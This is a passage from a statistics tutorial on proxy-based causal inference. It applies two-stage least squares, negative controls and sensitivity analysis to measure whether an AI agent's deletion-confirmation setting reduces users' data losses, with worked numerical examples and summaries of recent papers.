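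Before estimating the effect, the analyst checks the odds ratio between W and Z, adjusted for X. This is the odds that W is "yes" among people whose Z is "yes", divided by the same odds among people whose Z is "no". An odds ratio near 1 suggests that at least one model's outputs are unrelated to the trait. A very high one suggests that the texts share something besides the trait. Chen and colleagues proceed only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies between 1 and an upper limit that the analyst chooses (2 in their experiments).

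They first tested the method on simulated data with a true effect of 1.3.

| Source of the two answers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces, one model | 1.35–1.42 | 1.304 |
| Separate pieces, two models | 1.82–1.94 | 1.343 |
| Same piece, two models | 7.90–8.41 | 1.407 |
| Same piece, one model | About 10¹⁶ | 1.430 |

The confidence intervals for the effect included the true value only when the two answers came from separate pieces. The check correctly rejected the other two designs.

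A harder test used real diagnoses and clinical notes from a hospital's critical care units, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The models were FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, both much weaker than the language models of 2026. When both models were used, the check accepted the proxies for heart failure inferred from heart-scan reports and nursing notes, and those for coronary artery disease inferred from heart-scan and radiology reports. Both estimates had little bias. The check rejected the proxies for coronary artery disease inferred from radiology and nursing notes, and that estimate was biased. Some of those patients had other conditions, such as lung cancer, that influenced both sets of notes.

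The upper limit of 2 doesn't suit every dataset. In case 2, the odds ratio between getting weekly reports and never having reset a password is 1.96, with an interval of about 1.81 to 2.13, so the check would reject a valid pair. When account age also influences both proxies, the odds ratio falls to 1.65 and the pair passes, although its estimate has the wrong sign. Two accurate models would also fail the check. If half the users are cautious and each model judges caution correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, the odds ratio is about 21. The analyst should base the limit on how accurate the models are likely to be, and should not treat a pass as proof that the proxies are valid.

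*Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reviews methods that adjust directly for embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. These methods require the text to contain everything needed to remove confounding. The paper also repeats a warning by Egami and colleagues that analysts can reach spurious conclusions if they use the same data to develop a text measure and estimate the effect. An analyst who tries several prompts for judging caution should test them on one set of users and estimate the effect on another.

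*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect AI measurements of the same hidden category in place of human labels. It extends earlier methods to more than three measurements and shows how adding measurements affects precision.

*ProximalFM*, from October 2026, still requires the analyst to divide the variables into X, Z and W. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) avoids this step. Its method learns a short summary of all the recorded variables and proxies, chosen to make the treatment groups comparable, and then adjusts for that summary. It can use images and other complex data as proxies. It presumably needs highly informative proxies, because adjusting for both yes-or-no proxies in case 2 removed less than a quarter of the bias.

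### Whether users' own chats can supply both proxies

AI companies have a lot of text from each user, but two chats from one person are less independent than notes by a nurse and a radiologist. The same deadline, employer or project may come up in both chats and affect how careful the person seems. If the product has a memory feature, one chat can also influence the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate social media posts by one person might work, but they tested only clinical notes.

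Their method also assumes that the text affects nothing except the models' answers. This is doubtful for chats with an AI system. If a user asks how to protect important files, the assistant may recommend the confirmation setting, explain how to make backups, or do both. The general conditions on the proxies would still allow Z to come from a chat that only led the user to turn on the setting, and W to come from a chat that only led the user to make backups. They would not allow either proxy to come from a chat that led the user to do both.

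The analyst can make the two pieces of text more independent by taking them from different projects, several months apart, and excluding chats that mention safety settings or backups. It would be better still to use text by different people, such as a programmer's instructions to the agent and a colleague's comments on the programmer's code, if the company may use those comments. Even then, two language models trained on similar data might both mistake a formal writing style for caution.

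### When some proxies are invalid

An analyst with many candidate proxies may not need all of them to be valid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) starts with a linear model, one valid W and several candidates for Z, some of which may affect the outcome directly.

Each candidate gives its own estimate of the slope that converts differences in W into differences in the outcome. With enough data, all valid candidates give the same slope. For example, if five opt-ins in case 2 give slopes of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.39 and 0.45, the median is 0.30, which is the correct value. Apart from chance, the median is correct if fewer than half of the candidates are invalid. With slopes of 1, 1, 2 and 2, the analyst could not tell which pair was correct.

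The analyst then uses the median slope to estimate each candidate's direct effect on the outcome. A version of the lasso selects the candidates whose direct effects are not zero. The analyst moves those to X and estimates the effect of the treatment using the rest as Z. If some candidates for W may also be invalid, the analyst repeats the procedure with each candidate for W and takes the median of the estimated effects. This also requires that fewer than half of the candidates for W are invalid.

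In simulations with 2,500 people, one valid W and ten candidates for Z, three of them invalid, the method had practically no bias, and 94% of its 95% confidence intervals included the true effect. Treating all ten candidates as valid gave a bias of 0.156, and almost none of the intervals included the true effect. With five invalid candidates, the method's intervals were about 30 times as wide as with four.

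Rakshit and colleagues also simulated ten candidate proxies for each role. When three of the ten in each role were invalid, ordinary regression, the baseline, had a bias of about 0.61.

| Invalid candidates for Z | Invalid candidates for W | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −0.598 | 0.614 |
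| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −2.270 | 2.289 |

The method works well until half the candidates are invalid, then fails badly. The simulated violations were also large, so they were easy to detect. A backup feature that changes the risk of a rare harm by one point would be much harder to detect.

Rakshit and colleagues then analysed data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart. They used each of ten blood measurements in turn as W and the other nine as candidates for Z. The method rejected bilirubin all nine times it was a candidate, and blood pH eight of nine times. Rejecting bilirubin is plausible because high levels can directly affect survival. A measurement that fails as Z for this reason may still be a valid W, because W is allowed to affect the outcome.

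In the method of Yu and colleagues, the analyst sets a minimum number of valid candidates for Z but does not have to say which ones are valid. The minimum can be as low as one, so the method does not need a majority of the candidates to be valid. It uses only patterns in the data that would be informative whichever candidates were valid. A lower minimum leaves fewer such patterns, so the remaining data must reveal more about the hidden trait.

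They simulated 3,000 people with one valid and one invalid candidate for Z, and a true effect of 2.

| Method | Bias | Intervals that include the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least one valid candidate, identity unknown | 0.000 | 96% |
| Standard proxy method with the valid candidate | 0.001 | 96% |
| Standard proxy method with the invalid candidate | 0.260 | 45% |
| Ordinary adjustment for all recorded variables | 0.156 | 0% |

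Using the invalid candidate caused more bias than ignoring the hidden confounding. The new method avoided this bias, though its estimates varied about a fifth more than those based on the candidate known to be valid.

The analyst rarely knows how many candidates are valid, so Yu and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with different assumed minimums. The estimates should agree, apart from chance, as long as the assumed minimums do not exceed the true number of valid candidates. In the same intensive-care data, with eight candidates, they estimated that the catheter shortened survival over 30 days by 1.25 days when they assumed at least two were valid, 1.28 days with at least four, 1.41 days with at least six and 1.20 days with all eight.

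This method still requires a valid W, which Yu and colleagues consider easier to find than Z, partly because past outcomes are often available. That advantage disappears when people turn on a safety setting after an incident, so the analyst has to find a W elsewhere.

Methods that depend on a majority can also fail on usage logs, because fields from the same product can share a flaw. If five opt-ins all trigger emails with the same backup advice, all five affect data loss and will give similar wrong slopes. Adding a sixth would make the estimate look more reliable without making it more accurate. The analyst should therefore look for candidates from different parts of the product.

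## Estimating with proxies when they are weak or only one exists

Even with a valid pair of proxies, an analyst has data from only a limited number of users. Estimating the effect with proxies takes far more data than a raw comparison, especially if the proxies only weakly reflect the hidden trait.

### Two-stage least squares

The simplest estimator is two-stage least squares, which Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues adapt from economics. Starting from a table with one row per user, the analyst takes these steps:

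1. Regress W on A, Z and X, with an intercept.
2. Use this regression to calculate each user's predicted value of W, written Ŵ.
3. Regress Y on A, Ŵ and X, with an intercept. The coefficient on A is the estimated effect.
4. Draw a new sample of the same size from the users, with replacement, so that some users appear several times and others not at all. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on this sample.
5. Repeat step 4 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form a bootstrap confidence interval.

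The bootstrap has to repeat both regressions because Ŵ is itself an estimate. Ordinary software treats Ŵ as exact in step 3, so it reports a standard error that is too small. Instrumental-variables software corrects for this automatically if the analyst enters Z as the instrument for W.

When W is a yes-or-no variable, a straight-line regression rarely models it accurately. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues show that this does not matter in large samples if the linear form of the bridge function is correct. The linear bridge assumes that the measure has the same effect at every level of W. To relax this assumption, the analyst can fit separate bridges for adopters and non-adopters, as in the earlier solution of case 2.

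### Why the estimate is noisy

With 10,000 users in case 2, the two-stage estimate has a standard error of about 0.017, compared with 0.006 for the raw comparison. Its 95% interval is about −0.074 to −0.006. These figures use a large-sample approximation, which treats the estimate as normally distributed. The raw comparison gives a much narrower interval, −0.125 to −0.099, but the true effect of −0.040 is far outside it. The two-stage estimate would need about seven times as many users to be as precise as the raw comparison.

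The noise comes from solving the bridge equation. The correct bridge for adopters is −0.02 for users who never reset a password and 0.28 for users who did. A wrong bridge that gives every adopter 0.064 predicts the loss rates of adopters with and without weekly reports with errors of only 1.2 and 2.0 percentage points, yet it is off by 8.4 points for users who never reset a password and by 21.6 points for those who did. Very different bridges can therefore fit the logs almost equally well, so small chance errors in the recorded rates can produce large errors in the bridge. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) measures its severity as the largest possible ratio between the error in the bridge and the error in the bridge equation.

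A common remedy is regularisation, which penalises bridges with large coefficients. This reduces noise but introduces bias. If a penalty halved the bridge's slope in case 2 from 0.30 to 0.15, the estimated effect would be −0.076, about halfway between the unpenalised estimate and the raw gap.

Estimating the effect on rare harms requires many more users. If every loss rate in case 2 were a hundred times lower, the company would need roughly 740,000 users for the effect to be twice its standard error. Even then, the 95% interval would exclude zero only about half the time.

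### Combining both bridges

The uptake-side bridge, q, weights users according to Z and X. The analyst can fit it without modeling the outcome, but the weights become very large if some kinds of users rarely turn the measure on.

Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, combine q with the outcome-side bridge, h. Their estimate of the mean outcome under setting a is

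E[h(a, X, W)] + E[1(A = a) × q(a, X, Z) × {Y − h(a, X, W)}],

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for users who have that setting and 0 for everyone else. The part before the plus sign is the usual estimate from h. The rest corrects it, using the weighted errors that h makes for users whose outcomes under that setting are in the logs.

This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it gives the right answer in large samples if either bridge is correct. The table shows its estimates of the loss rate in case 2 if everybody had the setting on. The correct rate is 10%. The wrong h gives every adopter the raw loss rate of 6.4%, and the wrong q gives every adopter a weight of 2.

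| h | q | Estimated loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 10% |
| Correct | Wrong | 10% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.4% |

If both bridges are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so it is usually small. But double robustness protects only against errors in modelling the bridges. If Z or W is invalid, both bridges can be wrong no matter how well the analyst fits them.

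### Kernels and neural networks

In case 2, the bridge has only four values, one for each combination of setting and password history, so a simple model can represent it exactly. If W is continuous or X includes many variables, a linear model may not be able to represent the true bridge.

Kernel methods build a flexible bridge from measures of similarity between users, while neural networks learn useful transformations of the data. Both can extend two-stage least squares. The analyst predicts the averages of many transformations of W, rather than W itself, then regresses the outcome on those predictions. The analyst can also search directly for a bridge whose errors, Y − h, average to zero for every combination of A, X and Z. Kallus and colleagues do this by training two models against each other, one to fit the bridge and the other to find patterns in its remaining errors.

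*Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings*, first released in May 2026, learns both bridges with neural networks and then combines them. A mean embedding is the predicted average of a set of learned transformations. The method uses one part of the data to predict these averages, another to fit the bridges and a third to estimate the effect.

The researchers tested the method on 4,000 simulated people under conditions that made one of the bridges hard to learn. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate.

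| Condition | h alone | q alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overlap | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Worst overlap | 9.7 | 27.4 | 8.9 |
| Most informative W | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Least informative W | 7.6 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

The combined estimate was always more accurate than the one from the bridge under stress. But with the least informative W, q alone was more accurate still, so double robustness doesn't guarantee the smallest error. In six of eight other simulated or partly simulated benchmarks, the combined method had the smallest average error. Most of the tests involved treatments that vary in amount or have a complex form, such as an image, so the results may not apply to a setting that is only on or off.

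Flexible models do not always outperform simple parametric models, which have a fixed form and a few coefficients. *Flexible Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference for Censored Outcomes* (2026) compares the two on simulated survival data. When the data followed the form the simple models assumed, those models and kernel methods did best. When the data had abrupt nonlinear changes, flexible models corrected large errors in the simple outcome-side bridge. They improved the doubly robust estimate less, because the simple uptake-side bridge was already fairly accurate.

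In the easier simulation, some estimates based on h alone had little bias, but their confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The standard errors treated the fitted bridge as exact, the same mistake as treating Ŵ as exact in two-stage least squares.

Two-stage least squares is a sensible starting point for most safety settings. It is preferable when the proxies have few categories or when few users come to harm, because a flexible model would mostly add noise. Kernels or neural networks become worthwhile when the proxies are continuous, the data include thousands of harmed users, and a linear bridge function clearly fits badly.

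### Detecting weak proxies

Suppose 55% of cautious users and 45% of incautious users in case 2 opt in to weekly reports, instead of 70% and 30%. Z is still valid and still satisfies completeness, the requirement that the proxies reveal all relevant variation in the hidden trait. But password reset rates now differ by only 2.6 percentage points between adopters with and without reports, down from 10.9. A chance error of one point in the corresponding difference in losses would move the estimated effect by about nine points, up from two. The standard error rises to about 0.065, and the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.167 to +0.087.

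An analyst with one Z and one W can detect this problem in the first regression of two-stage least squares. The F statistic for Z measures how strongly Z predicts W after adjustment for A and X. It would be about 125 in the original version of case 2, and about 7 with the weaker reports. Economists often treat a value below 10 as a warning that an instrumental variable is weak, and the same rule is a reasonable first check here.

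With several proxies, the overall association can be strong even if the proxies reflect one trait, such as caution, well and another, such as skill, hardly at all. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting this with the smallest singular value of a matrix of associations between functions of Z and functions of W. This value is zero if some combination of the functions of W is unrelated to all the functions of Z. For adopters in case 2, it is about 0.011 with the original reports and 0.003 with the weaker ones. Because the value depends on how the analyst codes the variables, it is more useful for comparing sets of proxies than as a fixed threshold.

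Wang and colleagues also study ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared coefficients of the bridges. In simulations with 3,200 people and very weak proxies, it reduced the typical error of h by 83%, that of q by 74%, and the bias of the combined estimate by about 96%. On the original scale, the remaining bias was still about 19 percentage points in an estimated probability, in the worst case across treatments and outcome thresholds. Their theory requires proxy strength to be large relative to sampling error, and they leave the case where the two are similar to future work.

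Weak proxies can bias an estimate without making it look noisy, so the analyst may not notice the problem. *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026), a study of HIV prevention, reports simulations in which estimates from weak proxies looked precise but were biased. The estimates could be stable in small samples and become less stable as the sample grew. An analyst should therefore report the strength of the proxies even when the confidence interval is narrow.

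### Weaker versions of completeness

Completeness is hard to verify even with unlimited data. Cui and colleagues cite a result showing that distributions where completeness fails can be arbitrarily close to distributions where it holds. Several papers from 2026 therefore look for conditions that are easier to satisfy.

Jung's method learns a summary of all the proxies and recorded variables, and it requires completeness only for variation that matters to the outcome. Jung constructs one example in which this condition holds but standard completeness fails, and another in which the standard proxy conditions hold but the new method's conditions do not. The new method is therefore an alternative to the standard one, but it is not guaranteed to work whenever the standard one does.

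*Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification* (2026) uses three proxies for each hidden trait, one of which only has to have a different distribution at each level of the trait. For instance, if three kinds of user had password reset rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, resets would meet this condition even though completeness would fail. But the analyst must find three proxies that are unrelated to one another among users with the same level of the trait, which is harder than finding two.

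### An application to heart catheters

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied two-stage least squares to the intensive-care data that Rakshit and colleagues later used. Doctors had placed a heart catheter in 2,184 patients within 24 hours and treated 3,551 without one. The outcome was the number of days a patient survived, up to 30. Doctors might have chosen the catheter for patients who were sicker in ways the records don't fully capture.

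| Method | Estimated effect on survival | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on recorded variables | −1.25 days | 0.28 |
| Two-stage least squares with proxies | −1.80 days | 0.43 |

Both estimates suggest that the catheter shortened survival, but the proxy estimate is larger and less precise. The evidence that hidden confounding caused the difference is moderate. Without hidden confounding, the coefficients on the predicted outcome-side proxies should differ from zero only by chance. The coefficient for blood acidity was 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

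A later analysis, *Proximal Causal Inference for Marginal Counterfactual Survival Curves* (2022), found a sharper contrast between the methods when it tested whether the catheter affected the chance of surviving to each day. The standard doubly robust method gave a p-value of 0.199, which is weak evidence of an effect, while the proxy methods gave a p-value below 0.001.

The proxy estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues chose four blood measurements and assigned them to Z and W according to how strongly each was associated with treatment and survival. They used oxygen and carbon dioxide as Z, and acidity and the share of blood made up of red cells as W. But carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic, so part of Z probably affects part of W directly, which would violate the conditions on the proxies.

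### One proxy with known error rates

One valid proxy is enough if the analyst knows its error rates, as in the earlier calculation of how many adopters are cautious. The proxy, W, must be unrelated to both uptake and the outcome among users with the same trait.

In case 2, let c and i be the numbers of cautious and incautious users in some group. Since their reset rates are 20% and 60%,

users with a reset = 0.2c + 0.6i

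users without a reset = 0.8c + 0.4i.

Solving these equations amounts to inverting a matrix of the four rates. The solution is

c = 1.5 × (users without a reset) − (users with a reset)

i = 2 × (users with a reset) − 0.5 × (users without a reset).

The analyst applies it to each combination of setting and outcome.

| Group | With a reset | Without a reset | Cautious | Incautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
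| Setting on, lost data | 128 | 192 | 160 | 160 |
| Setting on, no loss | 1,272 | 3,408 | 3,840 | 840 |
| Setting off, lost data | 496 | 384 | 80 | 800 |
| Setting off, no loss | 2,104 | 2,016 | 920 | 3,200 |

Among cautious users, the loss rate is 4% with the setting and 8% without it. Among incautious users, it is 16% with the setting and 20% without it. Both differences are −0.04 and each group makes up half of all users, so the analyst gets an average effect of −0.040 without using weekly reports.

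But the result is very sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the analyst believes that 25% of cautious users have reset a password, instead of 20%, the same counts imply that only 429 adopters are incautious, instead of 1,000. The estimated loss rate among incautious adopters doubles to 32%, and the estimated average effect becomes +0.027, which makes a protective setting appear harmful. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the logs.

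A company could estimate the error rates by measuring caution directly in a sample of users. Even with perfect measurement, a sample of 400 cautious users would determine their reset rate only to within about four percentage points. The estimated effect is −0.056 if the rate is assumed to be 16% and +0.001 if it is assumed to be 24%.

### The SPICE theorem

In April 2026, Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, extended this approach to continuous traits and proxies. Their SPICE condition, short for Single Proxy Identifiability of Causal Effects, applies to a proxy of the form

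W = b(U) + E,

where E is random noise that is independent of the trait. Different levels of the trait must give different values of b(U), and W must have at least as many dimensions as U. The analyst must also know the distribution of the noise, which must have a density whose Fourier transform is never zero. The theorem states that the effect is then identified, as long as W is unrelated to uptake and the outcome among people with the same trait.

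A Fourier transform describes a distribution as a combination of waves of different frequencies. Adding independent noise to b(U) multiplies its transform by the noise's transform. If the analyst knows the noise distribution, dividing by its transform recovers the distribution of b(U), which is enough to adjust for the trait. This division is impossible at frequencies where the noise's transform is zero. That happens with uniform noise, but not with many other common distributions, including the normal and gamma. Where the transform is close to zero, the division magnifies sampling error, much as solving the bridge equation does when proxies are weak.

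To estimate effects, Vollmer and colleagues train a neural network called SPICE-Net to reproduce the distribution of W among people with the same treatment and outcome. The network adds the known noise just before its final layer, so the values it generates before this step represent b(U). The analyst then adjusts for these values as if they were recorded variables.

Vollmer and colleagues tested SPICE-Net on four kinds of simulated data, with 2,000 and 5,000 observations. In seven of the eight combinations, it was more accurate than every other method that did not use the true confounder. In the eighth, it was more accurate than all of them except a version of SPICE-Net that estimates the size of the noise from the data. They have no theoretical guarantee for that version.

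Another test used a light tunnel, a device with lamps, polarisers and sensors in which the causal relationships are known. When the proxy had little noise, adjusting for it directly worked about as well as SPICE-Net. With more noise, direct adjustment and the version with unknown noise became less accurate, while SPICE-Net stayed close to the result of adjusting for the true confounder. Vollmer and colleagues measured the noise by setting the confounder to zero and recording how much the proxy still varied. A company cannot set its users' caution to zero, so it would rarely know the noise well enough to use the theorem.

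The theorem is more useful when a company adds the noise itself. The US Census Bureau, for example, adds noise from a known distribution to protect people's privacy. If a company did the same to its records of workload in case 1, the true workload would be the hidden trait and the noisy record would be W. Applying the theorem would correct for the added noise, but not for a trait like caution that the company never measured.

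### Single proxy control

Single proxy control (Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect on adopters without requiring the error rates of the proxy W to be known. It treats Y(0), the outcome a user would have without the measure, as if it were the hidden trait. The analyst uses non-adopters to find a function b(W) whose average among people with outcome y is y. Averaging b(W) over adopters then estimates their average outcome without the measure. This is valid if W is unrelated to uptake among people with the same Y(0).

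Vollmer and colleagues say the method generalises difference-in-differences. If W is the outcome measured before the launch, difference-in-differences uses b(W) = W + k, where k is the average change among non-adopters. This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that adopters would have changed by the same amount without the safety measure. Single proxy control also allows b to be nonlinear and W to be on a different scale from the outcome. *A Cross-Moment Approach for Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) describes a related method from 2016, which assumes that Y(0) and the proxy both rise with the hidden trait.

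Single proxy control replaces the parallel trends assumption with the requirement that Y(0) capture everything that links W to uptake. A yes-or-no harm rarely does this. In case 2, whether a user would lose data without the setting reveals little about the user's caution. Among non-adopters, 56.4% of those who lost data had reset a password, compared with 51.1% of those who did not. The function b has to scale this small difference up to the full range from 0 to 1. Only 28% of adopters had reset a password, so applying b to them gives an impossible loss rate of −436%. Using past losses as W gives the same result when caution alone determines uptake, although difference-in-differences gave the correct answer there.

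The method is more plausible when the outcome is detailed, such as hours of chatbot use per week, and closely reflects the hidden trait. *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding* (2023) extends it to treatments that vary in amount. Its guarantees apply when the treatment and the hidden trait completely determine the outcome, which is true of few harms from AI products.

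## Checking the estimate and deciding whether to randomise

An analyst can check only indirectly whether a prognostic score or a pair of proxies has removed all the confounding, because a direct check would require outcomes that nobody observes. The analyst can test whether some other comparisons come out at zero and some estimates agree, as they should if the method has worked.

### An "effect" where there should be none

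One test repeats the whole analysis with a negative control outcome, a harm that the measure cannot affect.

In case 2, a prompt before deletions cannot stop people from uploading a password to a shared repository. Suppose 5% of cautious users and 15% of incautious users do this within 30 days. If 80% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters are cautious, then 7% of adopters and 13% of non-adopters will upload a password. The setting appears to prevent leaks even though it cannot, so the two groups must differ in some way that the analysis has missed.

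The analyst can't simply subtract this six-percentage-point difference from the raw gap. That would give −0.052 instead of −0.040, because caution lowers the risk of a leak by 10 points and the risk of data loss by 12.

A failed test also doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong. In case 1, cautious users turn the setting on more often but are no less likely to lose data. The leak test would fail there too, although adjusting for workload gives exactly the right effect. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that measurement error or missing data can cause a failure even without confounding. After a failure, the analyst should find out what differs between the groups and whether it affects the harm under study.

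Another test estimates the measure's effect on the same harm before uptake, when the measure cannot have changed it. Studies of new policies often include such a test, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026). The analyst treats losses from the month before uptake as the outcome and adjusts only for data from earlier months. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) gives an example in which winning a lottery appeared to reduce people's later earnings by $5,740, with a standard error of $1,400. The same analysis of their earnings before the lottery gave a reduction of $530, with a standard error of $780, which is consistent with zero.

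*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports a less reassuring result from the job training data that Cerqua used. Various modern methods gave similar estimates once the treated and untreated groups overlapped well. But the training appeared to affect earnings in 1975, before it began, which suggests hidden confounding. Agreement among methods that all adjust for the same recorded variables is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are right.

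As with past incidents used as W, the test can mislead when harm leads people to adopt the measure. If a past loss raised the chance of uptake in case 2 by 15 points, instead of the 10 in the earlier example, adopters and non-adopters would have the same past loss rate, 14%. The test would then show no difference, although the selection bias in the following month would be about seven points.

### Disagreement between proxy pairs

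If two pairs of proxies are valid and the analyst has modelled both bridges correctly, the two pairs should give the same effect, apart from chance variation. In case 2, using weekly reports as a proxy gives −0.040, while using automatic backups, which themselves prevent losses, gives −0.020. The disagreement shows that something is wrong with at least one pair, but not which one.

With 10,000 users, however, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.017, so chance alone would often produce a gap of this size. The analyst would need on the order of 100,000 users to detect it reliably. Even then, two estimates that share a flaw can agree and both be wrong.

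*Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi, 2022) presents an algorithm that searches for proxies automatically. It tests subsets of a list of candidates and keeps those whose correlations fit a strict pattern, in which the proxies are related to the treatment and outcome only through the hidden trait. In simulations, it did better than ignoring hidden confounding and better than choosing candidates at random. It can help an analyst discard bad candidates, but the analyst must still use knowledge of the product to justify the remaining ones.

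### Why passing proves little

A negative control outcome may be too weakly related to the hidden trait to reveal bias from it. Suppose 10% of cautious users and 11% of incautious users in case 2 contact support about a bill. The rates are then 10.2% for adopters and 10.8% for non-adopters, a difference of −0.6 points with a 95% interval of about −1.8 to +0.6. The difference is not significant, so the estimate passes the test.

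But caution changes data losses by 12 times as much as it changes billing questions, so an interval of −1.8 to +0.6 points for billing questions is compatible with a bias in data losses of −22 to +7 points. That range includes the actual bias of −7.2 points.

*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) distinguishes two ways of testing for confounding. In a falsification test, the analyst presumes that confounding is small unless there is evidence against it, so a study with little data passes easily. An equivalence test starts from the opposite presumption, and a study passes only if there is enough evidence that confounding is below some limit. The billing comparison passes as a falsification test but would fail any reasonable equivalence test. For an equivalence test, the analyst must also specify how a difference in the control outcome translates into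 bias in the main one, which is usually a matter of judgement.

A negative control test can also pass because two biases cancel out, or because the control outcome shares only some of the confounders. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not specify the kind of bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% included a reason why the control should share the main comparison's bias.

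Tests on earlier periods have further limits. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that groups whose harm rates moved in parallel before uptake may not continue to do so. The test may also be too weak to detect a difference in trends large enough to produce a false effect later. If analysts publish only the studies that pass, they will tend to select those in which chance hid a difference in trends, which can increase the average bias. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) offers a version of the test for people who adopt at different times, which avoids this last problem under certain conditions.

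Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that make an effect look smaller, such as misclassified outcomes. To detect these, Bots and colleagues suggest a positive control, which is an outcome that the treatment is known to affect. For the confirmation setting, this could be the number of files the agent deletes without asking. If that number does not fall among adopters, the settings log is probably wrong.

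### Drift among simulated users

An experiment on simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people, can have confounding of its own. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed this with negative control outcomes in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A company that has no experiment on real users could therefore still face confounding if it gave each simulated user the agent with and without the confirmation setting and compared the results.

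A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model simulating him fills in the rest from the conversation. If the model has learned that careful people use confirmation prompts, it may simulate a more careful person whenever the agent asks for confirmation. The conditions with and without confirmation prompts then contain different people, although both started from the same description.

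Lin and colleagues tested six models in two kinds of setting. In a survey, the simulated users read a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority and then gave their own view. In the other setting, they discussed a book or film with an assistant instructed to praise or criticise it, and then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Each experiment used 100 personas, with 30 trials per persona in each condition, except for Gemini 3 Flash, where it used 10 personas with five trials each.

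The control questions asked about traits that should not change, such as race, citizenship and political party. For each persona, the researchers calculated the total variation distance between the two conditions. This is found by taking the absolute difference in the share giving each answer, adding these differences up and halving the total. If 60% answer "yes" to a yes/no question in one condition and 45% in the other, the distance is 0.15. Before any correction, the distances were substantial across models and datasets, although the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift in the film experiment.

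Chance alone makes this distance greater than zero. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers and no drift, the expected distance is about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition and 0.25 with five. This makes the Gemini results especially hard to interpret on their own.

The researchers then asked the simulated users for more details and added them to the descriptions, two at a time. In the survey, general details such as income and education initially increased the drift for several models. Details closely related to the question usually reduced it, and the estimated effects changed at first and then settled. In the book and film experiments, the correction worked for many combinations of model and dataset, but one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved.

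Lin and colleagues suspect that stronger models drift more, because they infer more from context. If so, the newer models of late 2026 may not solve the problem. Simulated users could help a company find confusing prompts before launch, but they can't replace an experiment on real people.

### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

A sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden confounding would be needed to change the conclusion. The table uses the earlier bias formula (the trait's effect times the difference in shares) to show how much of the raw gap of −0.112 would remain after adjusting for different traits that are more common among adopters.

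| Trait lowers losses by | Shares differ by 20 points | 40 points | 60 points | 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.076 | −0.064 |
| 12 points | −0.088 | −0.064 | −0.040 | −0.016 |
| 18.7 points | −0.075 | −0.037 | 0.000 | +0.038 |

An unmeasured trait would explain the whole gap if it lowered the risk of a loss by 18.7 percentage points and were 60 points more common among adopters than non-adopters. For example, if 80% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters had the trait, it would have to cut the risk without the setting from about 21% to under 3%. People who know the product can judge whether any habit is that protective.

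Analysts often compare the required trait with the strongest recorded variable. In case 1, workload changes losses by 12 points and its shares differ by 60 points, so a hidden trait of similar strength would be a serious concern. In case 2, workload is unrelated to both uptake and losses, so an analyst making this comparison would wrongly conclude that there is little to worry about. The Windows study by Young and Dillon passed a check of this kind even though its estimate was a quarter too large.

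Proxy estimates need a sensitivity analysis too. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show how to do one when the measure may affect the outcome-side proxy, W. With a linear bridge that has the same slope in both groups,

effect = proxy estimate + g × (effect of the measure on W),

where g is that slope. In the earlier example with password resets from after uptake, the proxy estimate was −0.025 and g was 0.3. If the analyst believes that the setting lowers the reset rate by between 0 and 10 points, the effect lies between −0.025 and −0.055.

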